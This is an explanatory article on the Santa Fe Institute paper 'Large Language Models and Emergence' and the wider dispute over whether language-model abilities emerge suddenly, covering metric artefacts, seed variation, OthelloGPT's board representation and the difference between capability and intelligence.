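# "Large Language Models and Emergence: A Complex Systems Perspective": the Santa Fe Institute paper and the dispute over emergent abilities

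## Sudden abilities in large language models, and the claim that they are a mirage

In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell asked whether the abilities that language models gain as they grow are "emergent" in the sense used in complexity science. All three are at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. Machine-learning researchers had already been debating the narrower question of whether these abilities really arrive suddenly since 2022.

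A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, which is split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. Researchers measure the model's error by its loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true next token, averaged over a large amount of text. A model that gives the true token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and at 0.9 the loss is 0.11. A lower loss is better, and even a small change in these probabilities changes the loss.

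Scale means the number of parameters in a model, the amount of its training data, or the computation used to train it. As scale increases, loss falls so regularly that researchers can fit a formula to it, called a scaling law. Most people care more about whether a model can add, translate or pass an exam. Researchers test such abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. The dispute arose because some benchmark scores did not improve as regularly as the loss fell.

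### Abilities that smaller models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) supplied the terms used in the dispute. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending a scaling law from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Performance on such an ability stays near the level of random guessing until models reach some threshold of scale, then rises well above chance. By contrast, scaling laws for loss had by then held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

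The best-known example is three-digit addition. The usual rounded figures are 1% of answers correct at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Krakauer and his co-authors took them from a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). They had circulated since *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), which plotted them as a "hockey stick". The measurements come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), in which Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in eight sizes. They gave each model 2,000 random addition problems, put fifty solved examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting), and counted an answer only if it was exactly right. The model with 6.7 billion parameters scored 0.9%, the 13-billion model 8.4%, and the largest 80.4% (80.2% in the main text). Memorization does not explain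 the success, since Brown and colleagues found only 17 of the 2,000 problems in the training data, and the model's mistakes often looked like a failure to carry a 1.

Addition was one of many cases. Wei and colleagues showed eight such curves from five families of models, and their full catalogue contains 137 abilities, according to Berti and colleagues. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, models of around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion did far better. Some techniques showed the same pattern. For example, asking a model to write out its intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only once models reached around 100 billion parameters.

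The most telling case may be Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed to beat chance on it even at 175 billion parameters, with one solved example in the prompt. Brown and colleagues suspected the network's architecture or its training objective and suggested a different design, but Google's PaLM, built on the same general plan, beat chance at 540 billion parameters. Competent researchers had drawn the wrong lesson from scores that stayed flat as models grew. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* concluded that the same can happen with harmful abilities.

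Wei and colleagues thought the size at which an ability appears could vary between models. They listed 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance although larger, older models did not, which they attributed to possible differences in data and architecture. They also anticipated the main objection, that a benchmark requiring an exact match could hide steady improvement until the model gets whole answers right. When they measured loss on six of the tasks, it improved at model sizes where the official scores were still flat. They thought exact-match scoring was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

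### The mirage critique

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) turned that objection into a complete alternative account, and won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* they supposed that a model's loss per token falls smoothly with its number of parameters N, for instance as (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative. The probability p of getting a single token right is then exp(−loss), which rises smoothly too. Now set a task whose answer is L tokens long and give credit only if every token is right. If the tokens succeed or fail independently, accuracy is p^L. For an answer of five tokens this gives:

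| Probability of each token being right | Exact-match accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The model improves by the same amount at every step. The number of wrong tokens falls by one each time, while exact-match accuracy barely rises at first and then jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that tokens are not independent, but treating them as independent reproduces the published curves quite well.

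Multiple-choice tests distort results in another way, which answers the point about classification tasks. The model gets full marks if it gives the correct option the highest probability, and otherwise gets nothing. If the probability of the correct option rises from 30% to 36% while a rival stays at 33%, the score goes from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, reduces the effect to its simplest form. A hidden score of a·log s + b rises steadily with scale s, but the test result switches from fail to pass when that score reaches the pass mark.

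Small tests make the problem worse. A model whose true accuracy is 0.2% will get every question wrong on a 100-question test about four times in five, and a reader of the plot will conclude that it cannot do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account in three ways. For the first, they collected answers from the GPT-3 family on two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they scored the longer answers by exact match, accuracy showed the familiar jump as models got larger. When they rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of token changes needed to reach the correct answer, performance improved smoothly. They then generated more test problems and found that even the smallest models beat chance under exact match, and that accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts.

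For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results. BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks, uses 39 preferred metrics, and at most five of these showed any sign of emergence. Among cases that a researcher had labelled by hand, two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of the claimed abilities. Google's LaMDA models were an exception because their outputs were public. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped under the multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score, a continuous metric based on the squared error of the model's probabilities.

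Lastly, they deliberately produced sudden abilities in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. They did this by training several kinds of image network and choosing metrics sharp enough to make such abilities appear.

The rescoring is the best of this evidence, because the two curves differ only in the metric. The image networks show that a sharp metric is enough to create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. The BIG-Bench analysis depends partly on the threshold for calling an ability emergent. It used an emergence score, roughly the total rise in performance divided by the typical step between neighbouring models, and according to Berti and colleagues it required a score above 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% on a task would give an emergence score of 8.5.

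The original addition figures allow a rough test of the theory. If each answer has three digits and each digit is right with probability p, then accuracies of 0.75%, 0.9%, 8.4% and 80.4% (for GPT-3 at 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters) correspond to p of about 0.20, 0.21, 0.44 and 0.93. The final increase is now moderate, particularly as it covers a thirteenfold increase in size with no model in between. But p still doubles between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters after hardly changing before, so converting to per-digit accuracy does not automatically produce a smooth curve. The calculation is crude, since many of the answers have four digits and the digits are not independent.

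### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence of the whole being greater than the sum of its parts. That claim goes further than the experiments do. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence, and it has drawn several kinds of reply.

One objection concerns the choice of metric. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 is wrong by only one token in edit distance, but its answer is off by 7,000. Berti and colleagues conclude that edit distance rewards similarity between strings and is a poor measure of arithmetic ability. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) likewise argues that an error in the leading digit should count for more than an error in the last. This seems right, but it doesn't address the main argument of Schaeffer and colleagues.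 They needed a metric that tracks the probability of each token, and edit distance is adequate for that. The objection does show that a smooth change in edit distance doesn't prove that the ability to add grows smoothly.

Berti and colleagues also re-examined the curves with extra test problems, which Schaeffer and colleagues had drawn on a logarithmic axis. On the longer answers, accuracy still rises from under 10% to nearly 100% between the last two model sizes, but the axis makes the rise look gentle. Whether to call it a jump is therefore largely a matter of taste, although predictability, the other half of the mirage critique, does not depend on the axis.

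Performance on some tasks jumps even when the metric gives partial credit, which is harder to reconcile with the critique. Wei and colleagues had found such jumps on tasks including French-to-English translation, naming chemical elements and turning phonetic script into ordinary spelling. The translation result is the weakest evidence of these, because the usual metric, BLEU, rewards matching runs of several words and so also compounds small gains. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), also saw thresholds persist under the Brier score.

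The most serious challenge to the mirage critique comes from a 2025 study by Gu and colleagues, described by Berti and colleagues. Gu and colleagues mixed a small set of invented, fact-dense biographies into a large body of web text and trained models of various sizes on the mixture. Models memorised almost none of the facts until the share of biographies passed a critical level, even after training on each fact thousands of times. A similar transition appeared as model size increased. They argue that training allocates a model's limited capacity where it reduces the loss most, so the model does not learn rare facts until it has ample capacity or the facts become common enough. These transitions appear in validation loss, which is the loss on text held back from training. The mirage critique shows how scoring can make a smooth change in loss look abrupt, so it does not apply where the loss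 on the relevant material is itself abrupt. A scaling law for text in general does not rule this out, because averaging can hide a sharp change in one small part of the text. However, invented biographies are a special case, and memorising facts is very different from the reasoning tasks that made emergent abilities famous.

Evidence on the other side comes from Sun and Wang (2025), again as Berti and colleagues report it. They analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, all from a public leaderboard, rather than a few flagship models. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. Performance followed continuous, often wavy curves, which flattened at around 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and became unpredictable beyond about 84 billion on the harder ones. This is a useful corrective to arguments based on five or six data points. But the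 leaderboard mixes models with different designs and training data. If each family jumped at a different size, the average over all of them would still rise gradually, so the result describes populations of models and doesn't establish what happens within a family.

Lu and colleagues (2024) disputed the word "ability" instead. Across 22 tasks and four model families, they found that nearly all the supposed emergent abilities vanished without solved examples in the prompt. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that the abilities come from in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt) combined with memory and linguistic knowledge.

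By November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, treated it as settled that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not others. That is a fair reading of the evidence, but it does not explain why the remaining jumps occur where they do.

### Runs that differ only in their random seed

A number called the seed determines a neural network's random initial parameters and the random order of its training data. Because training is expensive, developers usually train one model of each size, so each point on a typical scaling curve comes from a single seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when models of the same size are trained with many different seeds.

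The researchers trained small transformers, the same kind of network as large language models, on two toy tasks, counting and addition. In the addition task, the models wrote their answers backwards, with hints marking the position of each digit. The researchers trained them on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, so a model could succeed only if it had learned something about addition that applies to longer sums. Berti and colleagues report 200 to 250 models at each scale, with width and depth varied separately.

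At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some runs failing on the longer numbers and others largely succeeding despite identical data and settings. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of runs that reached at least 20% accuracy rose gradually, as did the average score of those runs. On the counting task, Zhao and colleagues found one seed whose scaling curve showed a sharp jump and another whose curve was close to a straight line.

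Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a successful training run scores 90% and a failed one scores 0%. If the probability of success at four increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%, the average score rises steadily from 9% to 27%, 54% and 81%. A laboratory that trains only one model of each size cannot see this steady rise. About a third of the time, it will get two failures followed by two successes and report that the ability emerges at the third size.

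On this account the jump is real, because a given model either has learned the procedure or has not, but the size at which the jump appears is partly luck. Zhao and colleagues do find one genuine threshold, in the number of layers. Transformers with a single layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. That minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so someone with only one run per size would probably overestimate it. The account may also help explain Sun and Wang's gradual curves, since an average over many models shows a changing proportion of successes even where single models show a jump.

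Zhao and colleagues tested whether exact-match scoring causes the split between failures and successes. They replaced accuracy with a continuous metric, which takes the loss on the worst token in each answer and averages it over all the answers. The results still formed two clusters under this metric.

They could not train hundreds of large models from scratch, so they approximated the experiment with two existing Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 different resets for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored close to zero because they did not produce answers in the multiple-choice format. At 10% they split into two groups, one staying near zero and the other reaching 25%,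 the level of guessing, or better. Above 20% all 80 were around or above that level. The larger model consistently reached the level of guessing or better with only 10% MMLU questions. Under a continuous loss metric, the smaller model's results at 10% still formed separate clusters, and were very unlikely to have come from a single cluster according to a statistical test (p < 0.001).

This is good evidence that curves from single runs can mislead, and that continuous metrics do not always make a sudden improvement look gradual. It is weaker evidence about the models that started the dispute, such as GPT-3 and PaLM. Nobody has trained PaLM eighty times to measure how often it learns Word in Context. The Qwen models are hundreds of times smaller than either, they kept most of what they had already learned, and their runs differed mainly in whether they had learned the answer format.

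All of these accounts rely on measurements of performance. Exact-match scores, edit distances, validation loss and the proportion of successful runs differ in how finely they measure a model's behaviour, but they all record how well the model performs, not how it works. Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word "emergence" for success that comes with a new and simpler representation inside the network. A performance curve, whether smooth or abrupt, cannot establish that such a representation exists.

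## The paper's position that emergence requires a simpler internal description

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell posted their paper online in June 2025. David Krakauer is a complexity scientist, John Krakauer is a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, and Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist who studies abstraction and analogy. Mitchell lists the paper as published in 2026 in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*. It appeared in an issue on world models, which are internal representations of how some part of the world works. In the issue's introduction, Safron, Levin and Klimaj ask whether the abilities of current AI systems come mainly from surface statistical regularities in their data. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell approach that question through a definition of emergence borrowed from physics.

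### From molecules to fluids

A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. A complete classical description would give three position coordinates and three momentum coordinates for each one. Engineers instead predict the flow of air through a pipe using a few bulk quantities, such as density, pressure and velocity, and equations that connect them.

Coarse-graining means replacing many detailed variables with a few summary variables. Temperature is a simple example, which Rizi works through in *What is emergence, after all?* (2025). In suitable units, it equals one third of a molecule's mass times the average squared speed, with a relative fluctuation of about 1/√N for N molecules. The fluctuation is 10% for 100 molecules, which makes temperature a poor summary, but less than one part in a hundred billion for a litre of air.

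A set of rules that predicts a system from its coarse-grained variables alone is an effective theory. Fluid dynamics is one, because its equations never mention molecules. It works because the bulk quantities screen off the molecular details: once the summary is known, the details add nothing to the prediction. In the notation of probability,

P(future | summary, details) = P(future | summary).

In practice this often holds only approximately. One of the paper's examples is economics, where interest rates and unemployment help predict a recession, though imperfectly, without anyone tracking each worker.

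*Large Language Models and Emergence* argues that emergence requires at least a coarse-graining, a shorter description of a system that leaves out detail but still predicts its behaviour. In a language model, the details are the weights (its parameters) and the activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a text). The paper traces the idea to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay *More Is Different*, and takes "different" to mean the new variables and rules that a large system makes possible. It argues that a simpler description of this kind, called an effective theory, makes prediction and control much easier, just as engineers can build a bridge without using quantum mechanics.

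The definition does not require a sudden change. A gas does not acquire a temperature at any particular number of molecules, because the fluctuation in temperature shrinks smoothly as that number grows. In the paper's view, a sudden change is not enough either. A program without its final control loop may fail completely and then work as soon as a programmer adds the loop, but that does not make its success emergent. The paper therefore agrees with neither Wei and colleagues nor Schaeffer and colleagues. An ability that improves smoothly could be emergent if the network has reorganised, while an ability that jumps under every metric might not be.

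### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

Quartz produces a voltage under pressure because of the way its silicon and oxygen atoms bond. No designer or selection process aimed at that property. "Large Language Models and Emergence" calls this knowledge-out emergence, in which complex behaviour comes from simple parts following simple rules. It uses the term knowledge-in for emergence in organisms, brains, economies and language models, which have taken in facts and rules from a complex environment through evolution or learning.

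Such systems can still have simple high-level descriptions. In a flock, each bird avoids crowding its neighbours, matches their direction and stays near them, and the flock as a whole steers around obstacles. The birds' rules came from evolution, but a useful description of the flock doesn't have to track every bird. Researchers can identify both the local mechanism in a flock and the global property it produces.

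A simpler internal description is harder to establish for a language model, because training adjusts every parameter individually. A good score may come from many separate adjustments with no simpler organisation behind them. "Large Language Models and Emergence" argues that, in the limit, the network would match its environment detail by detail and would need no coarse-grained model.

A system could score 100% on a test of adding two whole numbers below 1,000 in at least two ways. It could look up the answers in a table covering all million ordered pairs, or it could use the method taught in schools, which requires only the 200 sums of two digits with or without a carried 1. Only the school method gives the system a simpler description, and we can't tell from the score which one it used. Other behavioural tests can help, such as adding four-digit numbers, which the school method can handle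 but the table doesn't include. "Large Language Models and Emergence: A Complex Systems Perspective" is right that behaviour alone is not sufficient evidence, but behavioural tests can rule out some of the alternatives.

### Five conditions

According to the authors, the term emergence typically applies when at least some of these conditions hold:

1. **Scaling:** more components of the same general kind produce a new internal organisation, which has a simpler description.
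2. **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and its new organisation has a new description.
3. **Compression:** the system forms compressed internal representations and makes use of them.
4. **Novel bases:** the system discovers a set of building blocks, an internal "alphabet" in which it encodes regularities.
5. **Generalisation:** abilities that arise from one task help with different tasks.

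One proposed example of emergence through scaling is double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. "Large Language Models and Emergence" rejects this as evidence because linear and polynomial regression can show the same pattern. Suppose a statistician fits a polynomial to 20 noisy data points. Five coefficients may capture the trend. With 20, exactly one curve passes through every point, and it usually swings wildly between them, so the error rises. With 200, many curves pass through every point, and a fitting method that favours small coefficients can pick a smoother one, so the error falls again without any reorganisation that would count as emergence.

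"Large Language Models and Emergence" gives more weight to a result by Florentin Guth and Brice Ménard, cited as work in preparation. In a convolutional network, a type used mainly for images, the double-descent peak coincided with a change in the covariance spectrum of the weights from an exponential form to a power law. This spectrum gives the amount of variation along each independent direction, in decreasing order. An exponential spectrum that shrinks by a factor of e every ten directions falls to about 0.005% of its initial value after a hundred, whereas a power law proportional to 1/k still has 1% at the hundredth direction.

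"Large Language Models and Emergence" calls this an emergent capability. That is the paper's clearest positive verdict, although the network is not a language model. The example fits the paper's own minimum requirement awkwardly, because a power law spreads the variation over more directions, so a summary of the weights may need more variables than before. The spectrum is good evidence that the network reorganised, but someone would still have to show that the new organisation has a simpler description that predicts what the network does.

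Benchmark jumps are the obvious candidates for criticality. In a physical phase transition, such as a fridge magnet losing its magnetism when heated, one control variable (temperature) changes and one summary variable (magnetisation) goes to zero. "Large Language Models and Emergence" objects that language models have no clearly identified phases, and that "scale" is not a simple control variable, since it stands for an enormous body of interdependent text, billions of interdependent parameters, or both. The physicist Ross McKenzie adds in *Emergence* (2025) that finding the right summary variable for a new state of matter often takes great insight, and that true discontinuities exist only in infinitely large systems.

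The objection about scale needs to be more precise, because temperature also summarises an enormous number of variables. Unlike scale, temperature is a sufficient summary for many purposes. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM could do tasks that larger, older models could not, so data and design still matter once the number of parameters is known. The paper does name one possible case of emergence through scaling in language models, from a study by Chen and colleagues in which a sudden drop in loss accompanied a new internal representation of syntax.

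According to the paper, researchers know little about whether large language models form novel bases. The evidence on generalisation is mixed. Some abilities described as emergent later proved fragile when researchers varied the problems, but language models can extrapolate the behaviour of physical systems from sequences of numbers without further training.

### The board inside OthelloGPT

The paper's main example of compression is OthelloGPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues presented in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). In Othello, a move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li and colleagues trained the network on lists of moves from random legal games, and gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Only about 0.01% of its predicted moves were illegal. The error rate remained tiny when they removed every game that began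 with one of the four opening moves from the training data, so the network could not have relied on memorised games.

They then trained probes, small classifiers that take a network's activations as input, to recover whether each square was empty, black or white. Probes with a hidden layer got 1.7% of squares wrong, while simpler linear probes got more than 20% wrong. The network might not use the board information that a probe finds in its activations, so Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe indicated a board with one square changed. The network's predictions shifted to the moves legal on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the edit. This worked even for positions that no legal game could reach.

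Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg (2023) found that the representation was simpler than it had seemed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Linear probes trained on those categories classified more than 99% of squares correctly in the later layers. The researchers could flip a disc in the representation, and change the predicted moves accordingly, just by adding a vector to the activations.

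"Large Language Models and Emergence" says there was only weak evidence that this representation caused the network's predictions. That seems too harsh. Two teams changed the representation by different methods, and the predictions changed as the rules of Othello require.

Their other doubt is about compression. In a 2024 post, J. Y. Lin and colleagues argued that OthelloGPT had learned a "bag of heuristics", many rules that each cover a small part of the board. This is a problem if emergence requires the network's whole procedure to be compact. It is less serious if the board is the coarse-grained variable, because later layers could choose moves from the board alone even if a messy collection of rules computed it.

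Screening off can be tested in Othello because legal moves depend only on the current position and whose turn it is. Two sequences of moves that reach the same position with the same player to move should therefore produce the same predictions. Keyon Vafa and colleagues built a test on this principle in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). An Othello network trained on championship games failed the test, even though most of its predicted moves were legal, but one trained on random games did well. *Large Language Models and Emergence* cites this work for the difficulty of recovering an accurate world model, but the result for the network trained on random games is closer to evidence that it has such a model. OthelloGPT is still a small network that plays one game, and its designers did not have to make it larger for a representation of the board to appear.

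"Large Language Models and Emergence" finds suggestive but incomplete evidence for three kinds of claim about language models: that their abilities jump with scale, that they acquire abilities nobody trained them for, and that they form world models. The evidence is most suggestive for world models. The first two claims depend on the abilities being new, general and surprising given the training data, which nobody has conclusively established. Surprise is especially hard to judge because nobody knows how much of the world is described in text. If language contains a nearly complete description of the world, a model could acquire many abilities by absorbing that description piece by piece.

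### Problems with the definition

The paper is inconsistent about how much evidence emergence requires. Early on, it calls a predictive coarse-graining the minimum, but its conclusion allows the term when one or more of the five conditions hold. Four of those conditions mention a new description or an internal representation, so they can be read as different ways of meeting the minimum. The fifth, generalisation, can't be read that way because it concerns only what a system can do. If generalisation were sufficient alone, a behavioural test could establish emergence, which the paper denies for trained systems. The paper is more coherent if read as saying that a coarse-graining is always necessary and that generalisation is a sign one may exist.

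Compression raises a similar problem. The paper argues that familiar ideas such as learning and compression adequately describe most features of language models without any need to speak of emergence, yet it makes compression its third condition. Any network that learns regularities compresses its data to some degree, so the condition would be very easy to satisfy if any compression counted. The paper comes closer to a workable rule when it says that the strongest evidence is a system that operates directly on its coarse-grained variables, and the experiments on OthelloGPT's activations tested for this.

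Vladimír Havlík, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, defends a much broader use of "emergence" in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*. Each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, but Havlík argues that no one can derive a whole network's abilities from those operations, so researchers have to discover them by training the network and observing it. He attributes this to nonlinearity, which also makes training extremely sensitive to its starting point. He cites an experiment in which changing a single initial weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ had as much effect as choosing all the weights afresh. On this view, language models have emergent abilities in the same sense as other complex natural systems, whether or not anyone finds a simpler description of them.

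This captures something the paper's definition leaves out, which is how hard it is to predict a network's abilities from its equations. But it does not distinguish abilities from other behaviour. A large network with random weights is also nonlinear, and nobody can work out its output without doing the computation, yet it has no abilities to explain. McKenzie's definition is also broad. It counts a property as emergent if it is novel, meaning that the whole has it and the parts do not, so three-digit addition qualifies because no single neuron can do it.

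Part of this disagreement is about the purpose of the word "emergence." Havlík wants to explain why the abilities surprised the models' creators, while David Krakauer and his co-authors want the term to identify cases where a simpler theory is available. Their usage is more helpful to anyone who wants to predict or control a model, but even they may not have settled on it. In November 2026, *The Logic of Emergence*, by Wolpert and Krakauer, listed coarse-graining among several tools that researchers had applied only to narrow special cases, and proposed a more general framework based on mathematical logic.

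### Three tests for an emergent ability

Some later accounts make the 2025 paper sound more definite than it is. McKenzie reports that it found emergent capabilities in language models but not emergent intelligence, while the paper says the models demonstrate emergent capability "at best". *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) is more careful and describes OthelloGPT only as a potential example.

The paper's influence is clearest in the survey by Berti and colleagues. Krakauer and his co-authors had criticised an earlier version of the survey for neglecting effective theories. The 2026 version adopts their criterion and asks whether a low-dimensional circuit inside the network tracks an ability, whether intervening on that circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit screens off the weights, meaning that the weights add no further information about the behaviour once the circuit's state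 is known. Berti and colleagues say that most of the 137 abilities catalogued by Wei and colleagues have not been tested this way.

One of the best candidates in the paper comes from a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues of how models follow abstract patterns. Given examples such as "cat, dog, cat", a model must recognise the pattern ABA and apply it to new words. Yang and colleagues found that early layers convert the words into abstract variables, middle layers continue the pattern over those variables, and later layers turn the result back into a word. A simple decoder could identify the variables with over 98% accuracy on words it had not been trained on. Interventions gave evidence that models use this mechanism to do the task, and it appeared in three model families with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. Four versions of GPT-2, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, lacked a robust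 form of the first stage and did poorly on the task.

These results answer the first two questions well but do not settle the third, because a mechanism can contribute to a prediction without accounting for everything relevant in the weights. They also do not isolate the effect of size, since GPT-2 also had older training data and a different design.

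## The claim that capability is not intelligence

A language model could meet every criterion for an emergent capability and still lack what Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell call emergent intelligence. By this they mean that a system uses coarse-grained internal representations to solve a broad range of problems efficiently, often by using analogy to apply an idea from one problem to another.

### More with less

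The paper's main example is the inverse square law. Light from a small lamp spreads over a sphere whose area at distance r is 4πr², so doubling the distance cuts the intensity to a quarter. Sound in open air behaves the same way. Newton's formula for the gravitational force between two masses is F = Gm₁m₂/r², and Coulomb's formula for the electric force between two charges is F = kq₁q₂/r². Someone who knows Newton's formula only has to replace the masses with charges and G with a different constant, and allow the force to repel as well as attract, to get Coulomb's.

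The authors use the calculator as a contrasting case. Its designers gave it efficient methods for many functions, such as CORDIC, which computes sines and cosines with little more than additions and shifts of binary digits. But the calculator can't connect these methods or adapt one to a new purpose. The authors argue that a gifted mathematician is not a vast collection of calculators. Mathematicians often calculate rather badly, and what the authors mean by doing "more with less" is their strength in recognising the same structure in many places, which Henri Poincaré called "the art of giving the same name to different things".

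"Large Language Models and Emergence" anticipates that many capabilities of language models will exceed human ones, as calculators have exceeded human arithmetic for over a century. It also allows that a great many problems may need brute force, and that language models could be extraordinarily useful for solving them. A superhuman result therefore doesn't refute its claim that capability is not intelligence unless there is also evidence of how the system reached that result.

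"Large Language Models and Emergence" gives several reasons to doubt that current models are intelligent in this sense. Developers train towards benchmarks, which rewards piling up capabilities, and the models use a great deal of energy. Researchers at Anthropic also found massive complexity behind even simple responses when they traced the computation inside one of their models. This complexity is weaker evidence than it seems, because a neuroscientist who traced every neuron involved in adding 47 and 25 would find massive complexity too, and the paper doesn't conclude that people lack compact concepts. It points out that people can also be described at a higher level, where everyday talk of beliefs and desires predicts their behaviour without any neuroscience. Complexity in a model's individual components doesn't rule out a similar description of the model.

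### Learning from an instruction

People can pass on a compact idea with a few words or a sketch, which "Large Language Models and Emergence" treats as a mark of intelligence. Its main experimental support comes from a neuroscience study, *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (Courellis, Minxha and colleagues, 2024), which recorded single neurons in 17 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

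Courellis (2025) describes the design in *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations*. On each trial, a patient saw one of four images and pressed left or right, earning 5 or 25 cents for a correct press. Every 15 to 32 trials, all the correct responses reversed without any signal. A patient who had learned four separate associations would have to relearn each one. A patient who understood that there were two contexts could infer from one mistake that the context had changed, and get the next image right the first time it appeared after the switch.

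The researchers treated the neurons' firing rates as coordinates, so each image in each context is a point. With only two neurons, for example, image A might be at (1, 1) and image B at (4, 1) in context 1, while in context 2 they are at (1, 3) and (4, 3). Changing context moves both points in the same direction, so a rule learned from image A alone (is the second neuron's rate above 2?) also identifies the context for image B. If B's two positions were swapped, the rule would get B wrong every time. The researchers call a variable abstract when a simple decoder trained on some conditions also works on others. In the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, context was abstract in sessions where patients made the inference but not in sessions where they didn't.

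After the first session, the researchers explained the hidden structure to every patient during a break that averaged four minutes, then ran a second session with new images. Of the 12 patients Courellis compared, three had already worked out the inference on their own, five began making it after the explanation, and four made it in neither session. In the five who began making it, a representation of context appeared with a geometry like that in the three who had needed no help. It did not appear in the other four, and Courellis concludes that instruction alone is not enough.

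The experiment supports the researchers' claim that a verbal explanation can reorganise neural activity within minutes, though only five of the nine patients who needed the explanation benefited. Every patient received it, so there was no comparison group that had a second session without it, and extra practice may explain some of the improvement. The study involved no monkeys, although the researchers describe it as contrasting monkeys with humans. According to *The shape of our thoughts*, their own account of the project, the animal work is a 2020 study by Silvia Bernardi and colleagues, who trained their monkeys extensively before recording. The contrast is therefore between two separate studies, and no one doubted that monkeys would fail to learn from a verbal explanation.

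Krakauer and colleagues add that nobody has yet demonstrated this "instruction-mediated emergence" in a language model. Their claim is about the internal geometry. If a prompt defines a ★ b as 2a + b and asks for 3 ★ 4, a current model will answer 10 without any training on the new operation, but the correct answer doesn't show whether the instruction produced that geometry. The prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, but this doesn't rule out the effect, because Courellis and colleagues measured the activity of neurons rather than the strength of the connections between them, and a prompt changes a network's activity too.

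Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, came close to testing this. They turned the patients' task into text, replacing the images with invented words such as "baf" and "zir", and had each model predict the next response from the history of words, responses and rewards. Models made the inference in a smaller share of sessions than people did, but the share rose with size among openly available models. In sessions where models made the inference, a decoder trained to tell the contexts apart on one pair of words was right 85% of the time on a different pair, compared with 75% in the other sessions.

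Zeng and Wang also trained models directly towards the abstract geometry, without training them to predict the text of the task. The share of sessions in which the models made the inference rose from 16% to 43%, which is good evidence that the geometry helps. It isn't enough by itself, though, because a model can evidently represent the context abstractly without using it. Even in sessions where the models failed to make the inference, just before each new word appeared they already held the context in a form that a decoder could generalise with about 90% accuracy.

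These models had to discover the contexts from feedback, so the study reproduces the human result for learning by trial and error but does not test the result for learning from instruction. The obvious next experiment is to add a sentence to the prompt that explains the two contexts and measure the geometry again. Without that experiment, the lack of a demonstration is poor evidence that people and models differ.

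### How often people do more with less

Daniel Kilov, a philosopher at the Australian National University, disputes the Santa Fe paper's account of human intelligence. In *Emergence is Overrated*, he argues that people mostly rely on large stores of narrow, accumulated patterns, so most human thought would not meet the paper's standard for intelligence.

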